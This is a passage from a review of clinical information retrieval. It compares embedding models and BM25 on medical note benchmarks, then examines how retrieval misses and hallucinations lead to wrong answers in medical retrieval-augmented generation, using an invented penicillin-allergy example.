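Software made two queries from every document. The keyword query combined three to six capitalised medical terms and labels, such as "Cardiology Dyspnea Hypertension HbA1c". The natural-language query was usually the first sentence or two of the document's narrative. Only the source document counted as a correct result. The score was MRR@10, which is MRR except that a query scores zero if the source document is not in the first ten results.

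The comparison covered ten embedding models, two of which also ran with altered settings, making 12 configurations. Each configuration searched three collections with two query formats and four ways of splitting the documents, for 288 conditions. BM25 searched only whole documents, which added six more.

The table shows results for BM25 and six of the models when they search whole documents. The first number in each cell is for keyword queries and the second for natural-language queries.

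| Retriever | Dictated notes | Case reports | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic (general) | 0.768 → 0.889 | 0.460 → 0.950 | 0.288 → 0.509 |
| bge-base (general) | 0.759 → 0.882 | 0.459 → 0.883 | 0.253 → 0.494 |
| GTE-base (general) | 0.730 → 0.886 | 0.413 → 0.902 | 0.219 → 0.469 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small (general) | 0.711 → 0.862 | 0.410 → 0.829 | 0.273 → 0.454 |
| BM25 | 0.694 → 0.883 | 0.881 → 0.999 | 0.266 → 0.630 |
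| MedCPT (biomedical) | 0.624 → 0.725 | 0.569 → 0.720 | 0.212 → 0.201 |
| BioLORD-2023 (biomedical) | 0.581 → 0.769 | 0.225 → 0.884 | 0.162 → 0.419 |

With keyword queries, the embedding model Nomic came first on dictated notes, at 0.768. On case reports it scored only 0.460, while BM25 scored 0.881. Whether a team chose an embedding model would therefore have depended on which of the two datasets it tested on.

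### Dividing up the variation

Mikkelsen used analysis of variance to work out how much of the variation in scores goes with each factor. The method measures how far the scores lie from their overall average, squares those distances and adds them up. It then calculates how much of that total each factor accounts for:

$$\eta^2_{\text{factor}}=\frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

For example, Nomic's keyword scores were 0.768 on dictated notes and 0.460 on case reports, and MedCPT's were 0.624 and 0.569. These four scores average 0.605, and their squared differences from that average add up to 0.0493.

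Nomic's average is 0.614 and MedCPT's is 0.597, each about 0.009 from the overall average. The choice of model therefore accounts for $4\times0.00875^2=0.0003$, or less than 1% of the total variation. The averages for the two collections are 0.696 and 0.515, so the choice of collection accounts for $4\times0.09075^2=0.0329$, or 67%. The remaining 32% is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Nomic is 0.144 ahead on dictated notes and 0.109 behind on case reports, so these differences nearly cancel out in the averages. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal to someone who has only one kind of document, even though its share of the total is tiny.

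Across all 288 embedding conditions, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 40.8% |
| Collection | 24.6% |
| Query format | 19.2% |
| Collection and query format interacting | 5.2% |
| Model and collection interacting | 4.0% |
| Model and query format interacting | 2.9% |
| Splitting method | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 3.2% |

In Mikkelsen's analysis, the collection, the query format and their interaction total 49.0%, while the model and its interactions total 47.6%. Mikkelsen therefore concludes that context matters about as much as the choice of model.

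That conclusion depends on which models and collections were tested. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which were never trained for retrieval, scored below 0.17 on every collection with keyword queries. Leaving them out would reduce the differences between models, and therefore the model's share. Leaving out the synthetic notes, on which every retriever did badly with keywords, would probably reduce the collection's share. The results are good evidence that documents and queries have large effects, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages.

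These findings also apply to averages over about 500 queries. For individual queries, the model, collection and format together explained only 37.3% of the variation, partly because some queries are much harder than others.

### How far the rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of retrievers and checks whether the same one wins in both rankings. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then

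$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Mikkelsen's 13 configurations form 78 pairs. With keyword queries, 16 of those pairs change order between dictated notes and case reports and the other 62 don't, so tau is $(62-16)/78=0.59$.

| Collections compared | Keyword queries | Natural-language queries |
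|---|---|---|
| Dictated notes and case reports | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Dictated notes and synthetic notes | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Case reports and synthetic notes | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Most of the agreement behind the tau of 0.59 comes from weak configurations scoring poorly on both datasets. The seven best configurations on dictated notes also beat the other six on case reports, which accounts for 42 of the 62 pairs that keep their order. Among those seven, 12 of the 21 pairs swap order and tau is −0.14, so someone choosing between the strongest candidates would have learned almost nothing about case reports from the results on dictated notes. However, some of the swaps are between nearly equal scores, and with only 13 configurations the 95% confidence interval for the overall tau runs from 0.21 to 0.89.

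Retriever rankings agreed better across collections with natural-language queries than with keywords. Mikkelsen suggests that full sentences let embedding models use meaning, whereas keywords tie them to each collection's vocabulary. This is plausible, but most of the natural-language queries were sentences copied from the document that the retriever had to find, and good retrievers may behave alike on that task whatever the collection.

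### What changed when the queries changed

Switching from keywords to natural-language queries raised retrievers' scores by an average of 0.171 on dictated notes and 0.399 on case reports. BioLORD gained the most, going from 0.225 to 0.884 on case reports. MedCPT gained much less, falling from the best embedding model on case reports with keywords to the worst of the six in the table with natural-language queries. Mikkelsen links this to MedCPT's training on PubMed searches, which look more like keywords.

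The two formats differed in quality as well as form. One was a coherent passage from the target document, and the other was a string of terms that software had picked out by their capital letters. The comparison is therefore not evidence that doctors should type full sentences.

Mikkelsen checked how much the copying mattered. For 100 documents in each collection, GPT-4o extracted details such as the specialty, the diagnoses and the patient's age and sex, then wrote new queries from those details without seeing the document. The share of distinct words that the query and document had in common fell from 0.027 to 0.010 for keywords and from 0.049 to 0.022 for sentences.

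The average MRR rose from 0.458 to 0.701, whereas it should have fallen if copying had inflated the original scores. Keyword queries gained 0.350 and sentences gained 0.136, so the gap between the formats narrowed by about 0.21. Poor keywords therefore probably caused much of the original difference between formats. The clearest case is BM25 on synthetic notes, where the keyword score rose from 0.266 to 0.856 because the first set of keywords was full of stock terms that many of the notes shared.

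Part of the rise may come from searching fewer documents. In the companion study on embedding layers, Mikkelsen found that five models' scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.25 on average when the collections grew from 100 documents to 400 or 500.

The model rankings stayed fairly similar when the queries changed, with tau between 0.59 and 0.90 and an average of 0.76. This supports the broad order of the models. But the check accidentally used different versions of three models, and much of the agreement again comes from the gap between models with retrieval training and models without it. GPT-4o's queries are also tidier than those a busy doctor would type.

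### Document length and splitting

Most models did worse on long documents. OpenAI's model scored 0.515 on the shortest third of the case reports and 0.282 on the longest third. Each detail has less influence on the embedding of a longer text, as with drug names in long medication lists. MedCPT was the exception, scoring 0.548 on the shortest third and 0.599 on the longest, perhaps because it was trained on article abstracts. On the synthetic notes, which are all about the same length, several models did as well or better on the longer ones.

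Splitting the documents made little difference on average. On case reports, the mean score was 0.543 with 256-token pieces and 0.502 with whole documents. On dictated notes, the mean scores were 0.580 and 0.569. For one model, though, the choice of splitting method changed the score by 0.106.

The test was unlikely to show a large effect because any piece of the right document counted as a hit, even one without the answer, and each query needed only one document. The number of pieces is also puzzling. At most about a quarter of the documents in each collection were longer than 512 tokens, so cutting at 512 tokens should have left most documents whole. Yet the reported total is between 987 and 1,067 pieces from 500 documents.

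The companion study shows that results can depend on which part of a document a model reads. The embedding model bge-base scored 0.872 when it read the first 512 tokens of each document and 0.790 when it read the last 512. Mikkelsen's explanation is that clinical notes tend to put the main complaint and diagnosis near the top. A fact near the end of a long note would be harder to retrieve if the software cut the text off at the model's limit.

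### An earlier test on hospital records

None of Mikkelsen's collections consists of real hospital records, and the benchmark leaves out several stronger embedding models from 2024 and 2025, including NV-Embed. *Lessons Learned on Information Retrieval in Electronic Health Records* (Myers, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on notes from real hospital stays.

Half of their data came from the University of Wisconsin's hospital and half from MIMIC-III. For each of three tasks they took 10 stays from Wisconsin and 15 or 20 from MIMIC-III, and cut the notes into chunks of up to 256 tokens. The models had to find chunks that mentioned the patient's main diagnosis, any antibiotic, or an operation or other invasive procedure. With every combination of model, query wording and settings, the team tested 3,488 configurations. These are the mean average precision (MAP) scores:

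| Model | Type | Wisconsin | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | General-domain retriever | 0.403 | 0.475 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | General-domain retriever | 0.302 | 0.417 |
| LLM2Vec-Llama-3 | General-domain retriever | 0.229 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3 8B | General language model | 0.313 | 0.359 |
| Mistral 7B | General language model | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| BioMistral | Biomedical language model | 0.276 | 0.328 |
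| GatorTron | Clinical gap-filling model | 0.191 | 0.270 |

BGE-large performed best on both sets of records, although it is by far the smallest of the seven models and two of the others rank above it on a popular general leaderboard. GatorTron performed worst on both, despite having 8.9 billion parameters and being trained on a large collection of hospital notes, including some from MIMIC-III itself.

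Every model scored higher on MIMIC-III, but its notes are not necessarily easier to search. A random ranking's average precision roughly equals the share of relevant chunks, which averaged 23% across the MIMIC-III tasks and 13% across the Wisconsin ones. BGE-large therefore scored about twice the random level on MIMIC-III and about three times that level at Wisconsin, even though its raw score was lower there.

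Small changes in query wording also had large effects. With Llama 3, average precision was 27.4% for the query "primary diagnosis" and 36.7% for "patient's primary diagnosis". Some models did no better than chance at finding the main diagnosis. Myers and colleagues point out that no retriever could do this task perfectly, because a chunk may name a diagnosis without showing that it was the main one.

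The team had software label the chunks, so the labels have gaps. For antibiotics, it marked any chunk that named one. For diagnoses and procedures, it took the correct answer from the discharge summary and used BioLORD embeddings to find similar medical terms in the earlier notes. This let it recognise "left knee OA" as osteoarthritis of the left knee.

Zhao and colleagues criticise these labels for relying on exact matches, which would miss relevant passages and could make dense retrievers look worse than they are. The criticism fits the antibiotic labels better than the other two, which allowed for different wording. But all three require the chunk to name the item being searched for. A retriever would lose points for ranking first a note that made the diagnosis obvious from the patient's symptoms and treatment but never named it. Looser matching, however, may accept a related but different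 condition as the right one.

### Pooling and the E5-Mistral result

A language model produces a vector for every token, and pooling turns these vectors into one embedding for the whole text. Mean pooling averages them, and weighted mean pooling gives some tokens more weight in the average. Other methods use only the vector of a special first token or of the last token.

Myers and colleagues found that the pooling method made a significant difference for the notes but seldom for the queries. Mean or weighted mean pooling was among the best choices in nearly every case where the method mattered. For BGE on MIMIC-III, it even beat the first-token method that the model was trained to use.

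In Mikkelsen's benchmark, pooling seemed to matter far more. On dictated notes with keyword queries, E5-Mistral scored 0.062 with the recommended last-token pooling and 0.344 with mean pooling. According to the paper's text, the recommended version ranked last on every collection, but in the results table it is last only on dictated notes. Mikkelsen proposes that last-token pooling doesn't suit clinical text. According to the companion study, the mean-pooled version also left out the model's usual instruction text, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from pooling.

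The results from Wisconsin and MIMIC-III count against Mikkelsen's explanation. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is E5-Mistral with further training, and last-token pooling was among its best methods on both sets of real notes. The problem may therefore lie in how the benchmark ran E5-Mistral. A common fault is to put padding, the filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long, on the wrong side of the text. Last-token pooling can then return the vector of a filler token. Neither of Mikkelsen's papers shows that this happened, but a score of 0.062 from a model that does well elsewhere is weak evidence about clinical text.

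### Why studies disagree about BM25

*Code Like Humans* (2025) describes a system that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. In one test, the retriever had to match phrases that human coders had marked in the notes to terms in the official index of codes. BM25 did badly, with a recall@5 of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for a biomedical dense retriever.

| Test | Queries | What it searched | How BM25 did |
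|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, single-patient | Names of diseases, procedures and drugs | One discharge summary | Behind every dense retriever |
| Zhao and colleagues, multi-patient | The same names | 1,000 discharge summaries | Level with the best on MRR, behind them on recall |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Full questions | One patient's earlier notes | Behind dense retrieval |
| Mikkelsen, case reports | Keywords from the document | 500 case reports | Far ahead |
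| Mikkelsen, dictated notes | Keywords from the document | 500 notes | Behind four general-domain models |
| *Code Like Humans* | Phrases from hospital notes | Index of diagnosis codes | Far behind |

BM25 tends to do well when the query's words come from the text it searches. Mikkelsen's keywords came from the target documents, and the case reports are full of rare, standard terms, which BM25 weights heavily. In *Code Like Humans*, the queries were in hospital shorthand and the index was in official terminology. BM25's first 100 results included only 70% of the right terms, while the dense retriever's included 88%. Many of the shorthand phrases presumably shared no useful word with the matching official term.

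Some sets of questions about patient records similarly favour word matching because of the way they are built. In their later paper on long records, Myers and colleagues describe datasets built from templates such as "What is the dosage of |medication|?", where the gap is filled from an existing annotation of a note. If the annotation keeps the note's spelling of a drug, the question will contain the same word as the note, which BM25 can match, whereas a doctor might have used the brand name.

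Other tests are likely to favour embeddings instead. For their retrieval tasks, Khodadad and colleagues often had GPT-4o paraphrase a passage and used the paraphrase as the query, which kept the meaning but removed some of the words the query would have shared with the passage.

Long queries cause a different problem. Zhao and colleagues give an example from an older test, which asked for patients taking atypical antipsychotics "without a diagnosis schizophrenia or bipolar depression". BM25 would rank notes that mention schizophrenia higher, even though the query excludes patients with that diagnosis. CliniQ's queries are all names, so it can't show how a retriever handles such a request. For this reason, the same group added natural-language questions from other datasets when they developed DR.EHR.

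The number of patients matters because MRR depends only on the rank of the first relevant result. In CliniQ, fewer than one in ten of the relevant chunks for disease queries contain the query word for word. Suppose the share is exactly 10% and these exact matches are spread at random. A single summary with three relevant chunks then has a $1-0.9^3=27\%$ chance of containing an exact match. Across all patients, an average disease has 98 relevant chunks, and the chance of at least one exact match is $1-0.9^{98}$, or over 99.9%. The true figure is lower because some official disease names hardly ever occur in notes, but BM25 is still much more likely to find an exact match among thousands of chunks than among 17. Recall also depends on the relevant chunks that BM25 misses, and on that measure BM25 falls behind the strongest dense models.

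Relevance labels can favour one retrieval method over another. CliniQ's incomplete multi-patient labels probably favour word matching, while labels in older collections are incomplete in a different way. For *Test collections for electronic health record-based clinical information retrieval*, Wang and colleagues (2019) indexed 42 million documents from 45,000 Mayo Clinic patients and wrote 56 search topics. People could not read all those documents, so they judged only ones that five retrieval models had selected. Tests like this usually treat unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a newer retriever can lose points for finding a relevant note that all five models missed. Wang and colleagues report that a conventional retrieval model did best on most topics in their collection, but a model that searched for medical concepts did better on topics that required them.

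The source of the labels doesn't always change the result. *A deterministic multi stage retrieval pipeline* (2026) compared a new search system with a strong dense retriever on two groups of records, one labelled by a language model and the other by experts. The new system's recall was 22–23% higher in both groups.

How well BM25 appears to perform also depends on which models it is compared with. In CliniQ's multi-patient search, it easily beats MedCPT on MRR but ties with NV-Embed-v2. Cahoon and colleagues compared BM25 with a leading 8-billion-parameter model. The strongest models Mikkelsen tested were much smaller and older, so BM25's large lead on case reports might shrink against a newer model.

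### Different kinds of document and different hospitals

Mikkelsen's collections differ in genre, so the 24.6% share is not an estimate of how much results would vary between collections of the same genre, such as discharge summaries from two hospitals.

Even the effect of genre is hard to isolate. In Khodadad and colleagues' benchmark, general-domain retrievers averaged between 0.79 and 0.90 on PubMed tasks and between 0.51 and 0.57 on tasks from MIMIC-IV hospital notes. Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. The MIMIC-IV tasks included clustering (sorting texts into groups without labels), which every model did poorly, and the PubMed tasks did not.

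Hospitals write clinical notes differently. Mikkelsen cites a study of two Mayo Clinic sites where the structure and meaning of notes varied with the EHR system, enough to affect how well language software developed at one site worked at the other. Differences in templates, local abbreviations and copying habits could change which retriever works best.

The scores from Wisconsin and MIMIC-III give some idea of how much results change between datasets. LLM2Vec-Llama-3 came second of seven models on MIMIC-III but sixth at Wisconsin. Seven of the 21 pairs of models swap places between the two, so Kendall's tau is 0.33, lower than any value in Mikkelsen's benchmark. However, BGE-large came first both times, and several of the swaps involve models with similar scores. The datasets also differ in more than the hospital, since MIMIC-III covers critical care and the Wisconsin records came only from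 stays of five days or less.

Other studies use data from several institutions but don't compare them in a way that would explain why results differ. Khodadad and colleagues describe how Soffer and colleagues tested dozens of embedding models on records from Mount Sinai in New York and on MIMIC-IV. Results varied with the length of the text, but the tasks only involved matching texts, and the test is not public.

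*Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (Vithanage, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used notes from 40 Australian aged-care homes. A language model had to identify signs of frailty, malnutrition risk and agitation, helped by a reference file that the retriever searched. MedCPT had the highest F1, at 97.0%, and the general-domain model gte-large had the lowest, at 89.0%, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. BioBERT, which was close to useless as a retriever in Mikkelsen's tests, scored 94.3% and beat BGE-large. The final answers probably didn't depend much on retrieval, so MedCPT's higher score is poor evidence that it searches such notes better. The paper also doesn't break the results down by home.

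An older paper by Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Intrainstitutional EHR collections for patient-level information retrieval*, comes closest to a designed comparison between hospitals. It analysed parallel test collections at Mayo Clinic and Oregon Health & Science University, which worked together to develop Mayo's 56 topics. No published study appears to have done the same with modern embedding models, using the same queries, labelling rules and type of note at several hospitals.

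## How missed evidence becomes an incomplete or wrong answer

Retrieval scores measure how well a system finds relevant passages, but a doctor reads the answer that a language model writes from them. A missed passage may do no harm if another note repeats the same fact, but it may also lead the model to state the opposite of what the record contains.

### One allergy, five wrong answers

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man arrives at hospital with pneumonia in 2026. In 2014 an emergency doctor wrote "PCN: anaphylaxis" in the man's notes. PCN is short for penicillin, and anaphylaxis is an allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. Nobody entered the allergy in the structured part of his record. His new doctor asks an AI assistant that searches the notes, "Which antibiotics can he have?"

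| What the search supplies | What the model might write | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about allergies | "He has no known drug allergies. Amoxicillin is suitable." | The search missed the note, and the model reported a gap as a negative finding |
| Part of the evidence, a 2019 note: "Avoids penicillin." | "He has a mild penicillin intolerance. Related antibiotics should be fine." | The search missed the severity, and the model guessed it |
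| Outdated evidence, a 2009 note: "NKDA." | "His notes confirm that he has no known drug allergies." | The search found only a statement older than the reaction |
| Another patient's note: "Finished amoxicillin, no problems." | "He has taken amoxicillin without problems." | The search was not limited to the right patient |
| The 2014 note: "PCN: anaphylaxis." | "Start piperacillin-tazobactam." | The model had the evidence and recommended a penicillin anyway |

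The answer based on "Avoids penicillin" is partly right, which makes it easy to accept. But the doctor also needs to know how bad the reaction was, because doctors are usually more careful with related antibiotics after anaphylaxis than after a mild rash.

NKDA stands for "no known drug allergies", which was true in 2009, so a doctor who checks the citation will find a genuine note that supports the answer. The model could work out that the 2014 note overrides the older one, but only if it receives both. The warning can also go out of date. If an allergy clinic had tested the man in 2022 and found that he could take penicillin safely, a search that returned only "PCN: anaphylaxis" would lead his doctor to avoid a good treatment.

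The software can retrieve another patient's note if its patient filter fails or if somebody has filed a letter in the wrong record. A chunk from the middle of that letter may not contain a name, so the model has little chance of detecting the mistake.

Models also tend to accept claims in medical notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that gave nine leading models more than a million prompts and found that they can repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes. The researchers planted those claims, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals, but a real note that is outdated or misfiled looks at least as authentic.

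The model already had the right note when it recommended piperacillin-tazobactam, so better retrieval would not have prevented the recommendation. The model may have failed to connect piperacillin with penicillin, or it may have misread "PCN", which can also mean percutaneous nephrostomy, a tube that drains a kidney through the skin.

### "Not found" and "not in the record"

If a search finds no allergy, the model can accurately write that the retrieved passages mention none. "The record mentions no allergy" is a stronger claim, justified only if the search missed nothing. "The patient has no allergies" would not be justified even if someone had read every note, because the record may be incomplete.

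How much a failed search tells the doctor depends on how good the search is and how likely the fact was to be there. Suppose 10% of patients have a serious drug allergy somewhere in their notes, and the search finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a patient has a recorded allergy, given that the search found none, is

$$P(\text{recorded}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{0.10\times0.20}{0.10\times0.20+0.90}=0.022$$

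That is about one patient in 46, which is much better than one in ten but still a large risk for a drug that could kill. If the search found 95% of recorded allergies, the chance would fall to one in 181.

Some facts appear in almost every record, such as the dose of a drug the patient left hospital with. If 95% of records contain the dose and the search again finds it 80% of the time when it is there, then when the search returns "not found", there is a 79% chance that the dose is in the record and retrieval missed it.

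Wael Salloum, who co-founded a company in this field, told MDedge of cases in which a patient had drug allergies but the system's summary said "no known drug allergies". This is an anecdote, and it doesn't show whether the search missed the allergy or the model left it out.

Ideally, a model that lacks the evidence would abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating what it could not find. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models with insufficient context often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. The 2025 study itself did not measure abstention.

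### Following the evidence step by step

Researchers can separate retrieval errors from writing errors by checking whether the passages given to the model contained the needed fact, or by giving the model the right passage and seeing whether the answer improves.

Kim and colleagues took the first approach, using 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with 1,924 must-have facts drawn from expert answers. MedCPT searched a collection that included PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia, and supplied 16 passages per question. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answered each question with and without the passages. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgments about which facts were in the passages, which passages the models cited, and what appeared in the answers.

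Only 21.8% of the passages contained any part of a must-have fact, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those that Llama cited covered 22.1%.

Overall, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. GPT-4o's answers contained no factual error 68% of the time without retrieved passages and 62% of the time with them, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. The experts agreed only moderately about what counted as an error, so this drop is less certain than the retrieval figures.

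The table shows the percentage of must-have facts that reached the answers, first without passages and then with them:

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence of what a retrieval miss does. When the search missed a fact, both models were less likely to include it than if they had received no passages. For Llama, the drop was more than seven points. The passages seem to have kept the models from including facts they would otherwise have written from memory.

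The difference between the top two rows is harder to interpret. A model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a source for it, so sorting facts by citation would produce some of that gap even if the passages had no effect. A model can also use a passage without citing it, or cite one that played no part in its answer.

GPT-4o still stated 56% of the facts that the search had missed, because it had learned them in training. A model can't recall facts from a patient's record this way, so retrieval misses should harm answers more there than they did in this study.

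### Passages that mislead the model

The retrieved text can also introduce errors. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were factual, compared with 97.1% when it cited a relevant one. The difference was larger for Llama, with 85.3% factual when it cited an irrelevant passage and 94.0% when it cited a relevant one.

In one case, a search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that material in its answer. In another, GPT-4o said that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined which doses were safe. The ibuprofen answer is more likely to mislead a doctor, because its source is about the right drug.

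Retrieval can make stronger models less accurate as well. In a revised version of the paper, Kim and colleagues tested nine models on 2,374 exam-style questions, and ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of them. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on these questions and by 5.0 points on 1,278 difficult cases published by the medical journal *JAMA*. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what the passages contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead.

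The team then built an improved version that searches with the model's own draft answer and uses a second model to filter out irrelevant passages. It beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models. But GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower on each test than it did without retrieval, a difference within the margin of error on the exam questions.

Searching with a draft answer can also repeat the draft's mistake. In one child's case, the first draft favoured parvovirus B19, so the search looked for evidence of that infection and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne disease the child had.

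These results are a good reason to doubt that adding medical literature always helps. They are weaker evidence about searching a patient's own notes, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

### OGCaReBench

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGCaReBench, which tests retrieval on medical knowledge that models are less likely to have memorised. The benchmark is built from published case reports of unusual treatments and tests. Some doctors consult such reports when standard guidelines don't cover a patient.

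The study started with 53,617 open-access case reports and kept 28,219 that few later articles had cited. GPT-5.2 used a random 1,500 of these to write questions that describe a patient up to a decision point and ask for the next step. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as the patient's age, replaced some terms with synonyms and added unrelated illnesses, so that each question would not simply match its source. Eight physicians rated the results, and 639 questions passed.

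The team tested 15 retrievers on finding the source report among all 53,617. Here are seven of them, with the percentage of questions for which the right report came first or in the top five:

| Retriever | Type | First | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | General-domain | 64.3 | 82.9 |
| BMRetriever-410M | Biomedical | 60.6 | 76.5 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 56.0 | 72.6 |
| BGE-base | General-domain | 53.8 | 73.9 |
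| MedEmbed-large | Biomedical | 50.4 | 73.1 |
| MedCPT | Biomedical | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| MiniLM | General-domain | 16.7 | 31.5 |

Nine of the 15 retrievers ranked the right report first less than half the time. MedCPT came second to last, which suggests that Kim and colleagues might have found more relevant passages with another retriever. But Lee and colleagues list only MedCPT's query encoder. If they also used it for the documents, instead of the encoder made for articles, this would have lowered MedCPT's score.

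How the software handled long reports mattered more than the choice between the best retrievers. The reports average 2,730 tokens. When the software cut off every report and question after 512 tokens, BGE-large ranked the right report first 35.2% of the time, compared with 64.3% when it searched overlapping chunks of the full text. Re-ranking did not reliably help. MedCPT's re-ranker greatly improved the weakest retriever but barely changed BGE-large's recall, and a general-domain re-ranker lowered the recall of all 14 dense retrievers.

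Nine language models then answered the questions. These are the percentages correct for four of them, using reports that BGE-large retrieved:

| Model | No retrieval | Top report | Top five reports | Right report supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 78.7 |

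Retrieval was far more useful here than in Kim and colleagues' study, partly because every question came from a report in the collection, so there was always a right document to find. A doctor with a truly new case may not have a matching report to find.

GPT-5.2 got 17.8% of the questions wrong with five retrieved reports, and 10.2% wrong even when it was given the right report. Roughly 7.6 percentage points of its errors therefore came from retrieval, and the rest came from how it used the report or from the grading.

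A simple calculation also gives an idea of how much the wrong reports distracted the models. Suppose a model does as well as in the last column whenever the right report is among those it receives, and as well as with no retrieval whenever it isn't. If the retriever finds the right report for a share $r$ of the questions, the expected accuracy is

$$A=r\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-r)\,A_{\text{none}}$$

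For GPT-5.2 with five reports, this gives $0.829\times89.8+0.171\times56.0=84.0$, close to the real score of 82.2, so the extra reports apparently did little harm. For MedGemma the formula gives 71.6, but it scored 59.8. Five average reports fit easily in MedGemma's context window, so it probably lost those 12 points because the extra text distracted it. With only the top report, it scored 63.4, almost exactly the 63.8 the formula predicts. The calculation assumes the questions BGE-large failed on were no harder than the others, which may not be true.

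A weaker model may therefore do worse when given more passages, even though they are more likely to include the right one.

### Wrong answers from the right report

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors that models made with the right report in front of them into five types. GPT-5.1 did the sorting, and the team spot-checked it. Each type has an example from the paper:

| Type of error | Answer from the report | Model's answer |
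|---|---|---|
| Not grounded in the document | A CT scan of the heart's arteries | Ultrasound from inside the artery, which the doctors had already done |
| Answering a different task | Arrange urgent angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels | Urgent angiography, and then block the bleeding vessel |
| Wrong level of detail | Remove part of the jejunum, a section of the small bowel | "Conversion surgery", which names only the general strategy |
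| Wrong stage | Inflate the catheter's balloon | Advance the guidewire, which is the step after that |
| Lost qualifier | Readmit the patient, start pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan | Start pembrolizumab |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. A doctor who followed the advice on angiography would do the right thing first and then treat the bleeding, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models, more than 40% of each model's errors came from answering a different task, so GPT-5.2's 10.2% error rate probably overstates how often it would mislead a doctor. Some questions may also have more than one reasonable answer.

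MedGemma's most common problem, failing to extract or use the answer in the report, was more worrying and accounted for 35.3% of its errors. In the allergy example, that would be like receiving "PCN: anaphylaxis" and recommending amoxicillin. An answer that lost a qualifier would warn of a penicillin allergy but leave out the anaphylaxis.

GPT-5.2 helped write the questions, answered them and graded the answers, which could favour it over the other models. Physicians agreed with its grading 93% of the time in a sample of 100, so the grading probably doesn't explain the large gains from retrieval. The benchmark can't show whether models abstain when they should, because it requires one best answer and a refusal would count as a mismatch.

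### Errors in summaries of real records

The Mount Sinai hospital system evaluated an assistant in Epic that summarises hospital patients' records. The tool wrote 706 summaries and used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a news article about the evaluation's preprint.

The article describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record, but the low figure may be partly deliberate. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* says that Inpatient Insights, apparently the same product, analyses recent patient data. Much of a long record is also copied text. The 5.8% therefore doesn't show how much relevant evidence the tool missed, and the article doesn't report how many of the unused notes mattered. But a tool that reads only recent notes would miss an allergy recorded in 2014 unless one of those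 notes repeated it.

The researchers also split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 separate statements and had software check each one. It flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, meaning the record doesn't support them. Its judgments matched physicians' on 96.95% of statements in a validation set from only five summaries. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm and that rate held for all the statements, nearly 9% would be unsupported. This is much higher than the under 1% in the Stanford benchmark. The two studies used different tools, tasks and definitions, so they don't show which figure is more typical.

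When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version also meant the same as the old one only 37.9% of the time. Some of the differences presumably came from newer notes or harmless changes in emphasis, but a doctor who reads only one version could miss a fact that appears in the other.

Omissions also occur when there is little to search. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. Each summary covered a single visit, so most of these omissions were probably errors in writing rather than retrieval. Long records, however, can exceed the amount of text a model can take in. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 75 of 208 AI summaries negatively,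 and their complaints included both missing information and omissions caused by input length limits.

### Which errors clinicians catch

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to check what the model writes. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial that tested how well this works in a children's emergency department. The trial randomly assigned 153 children to discharge papers made from a standard template or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of them, including 58 with AI drafts.

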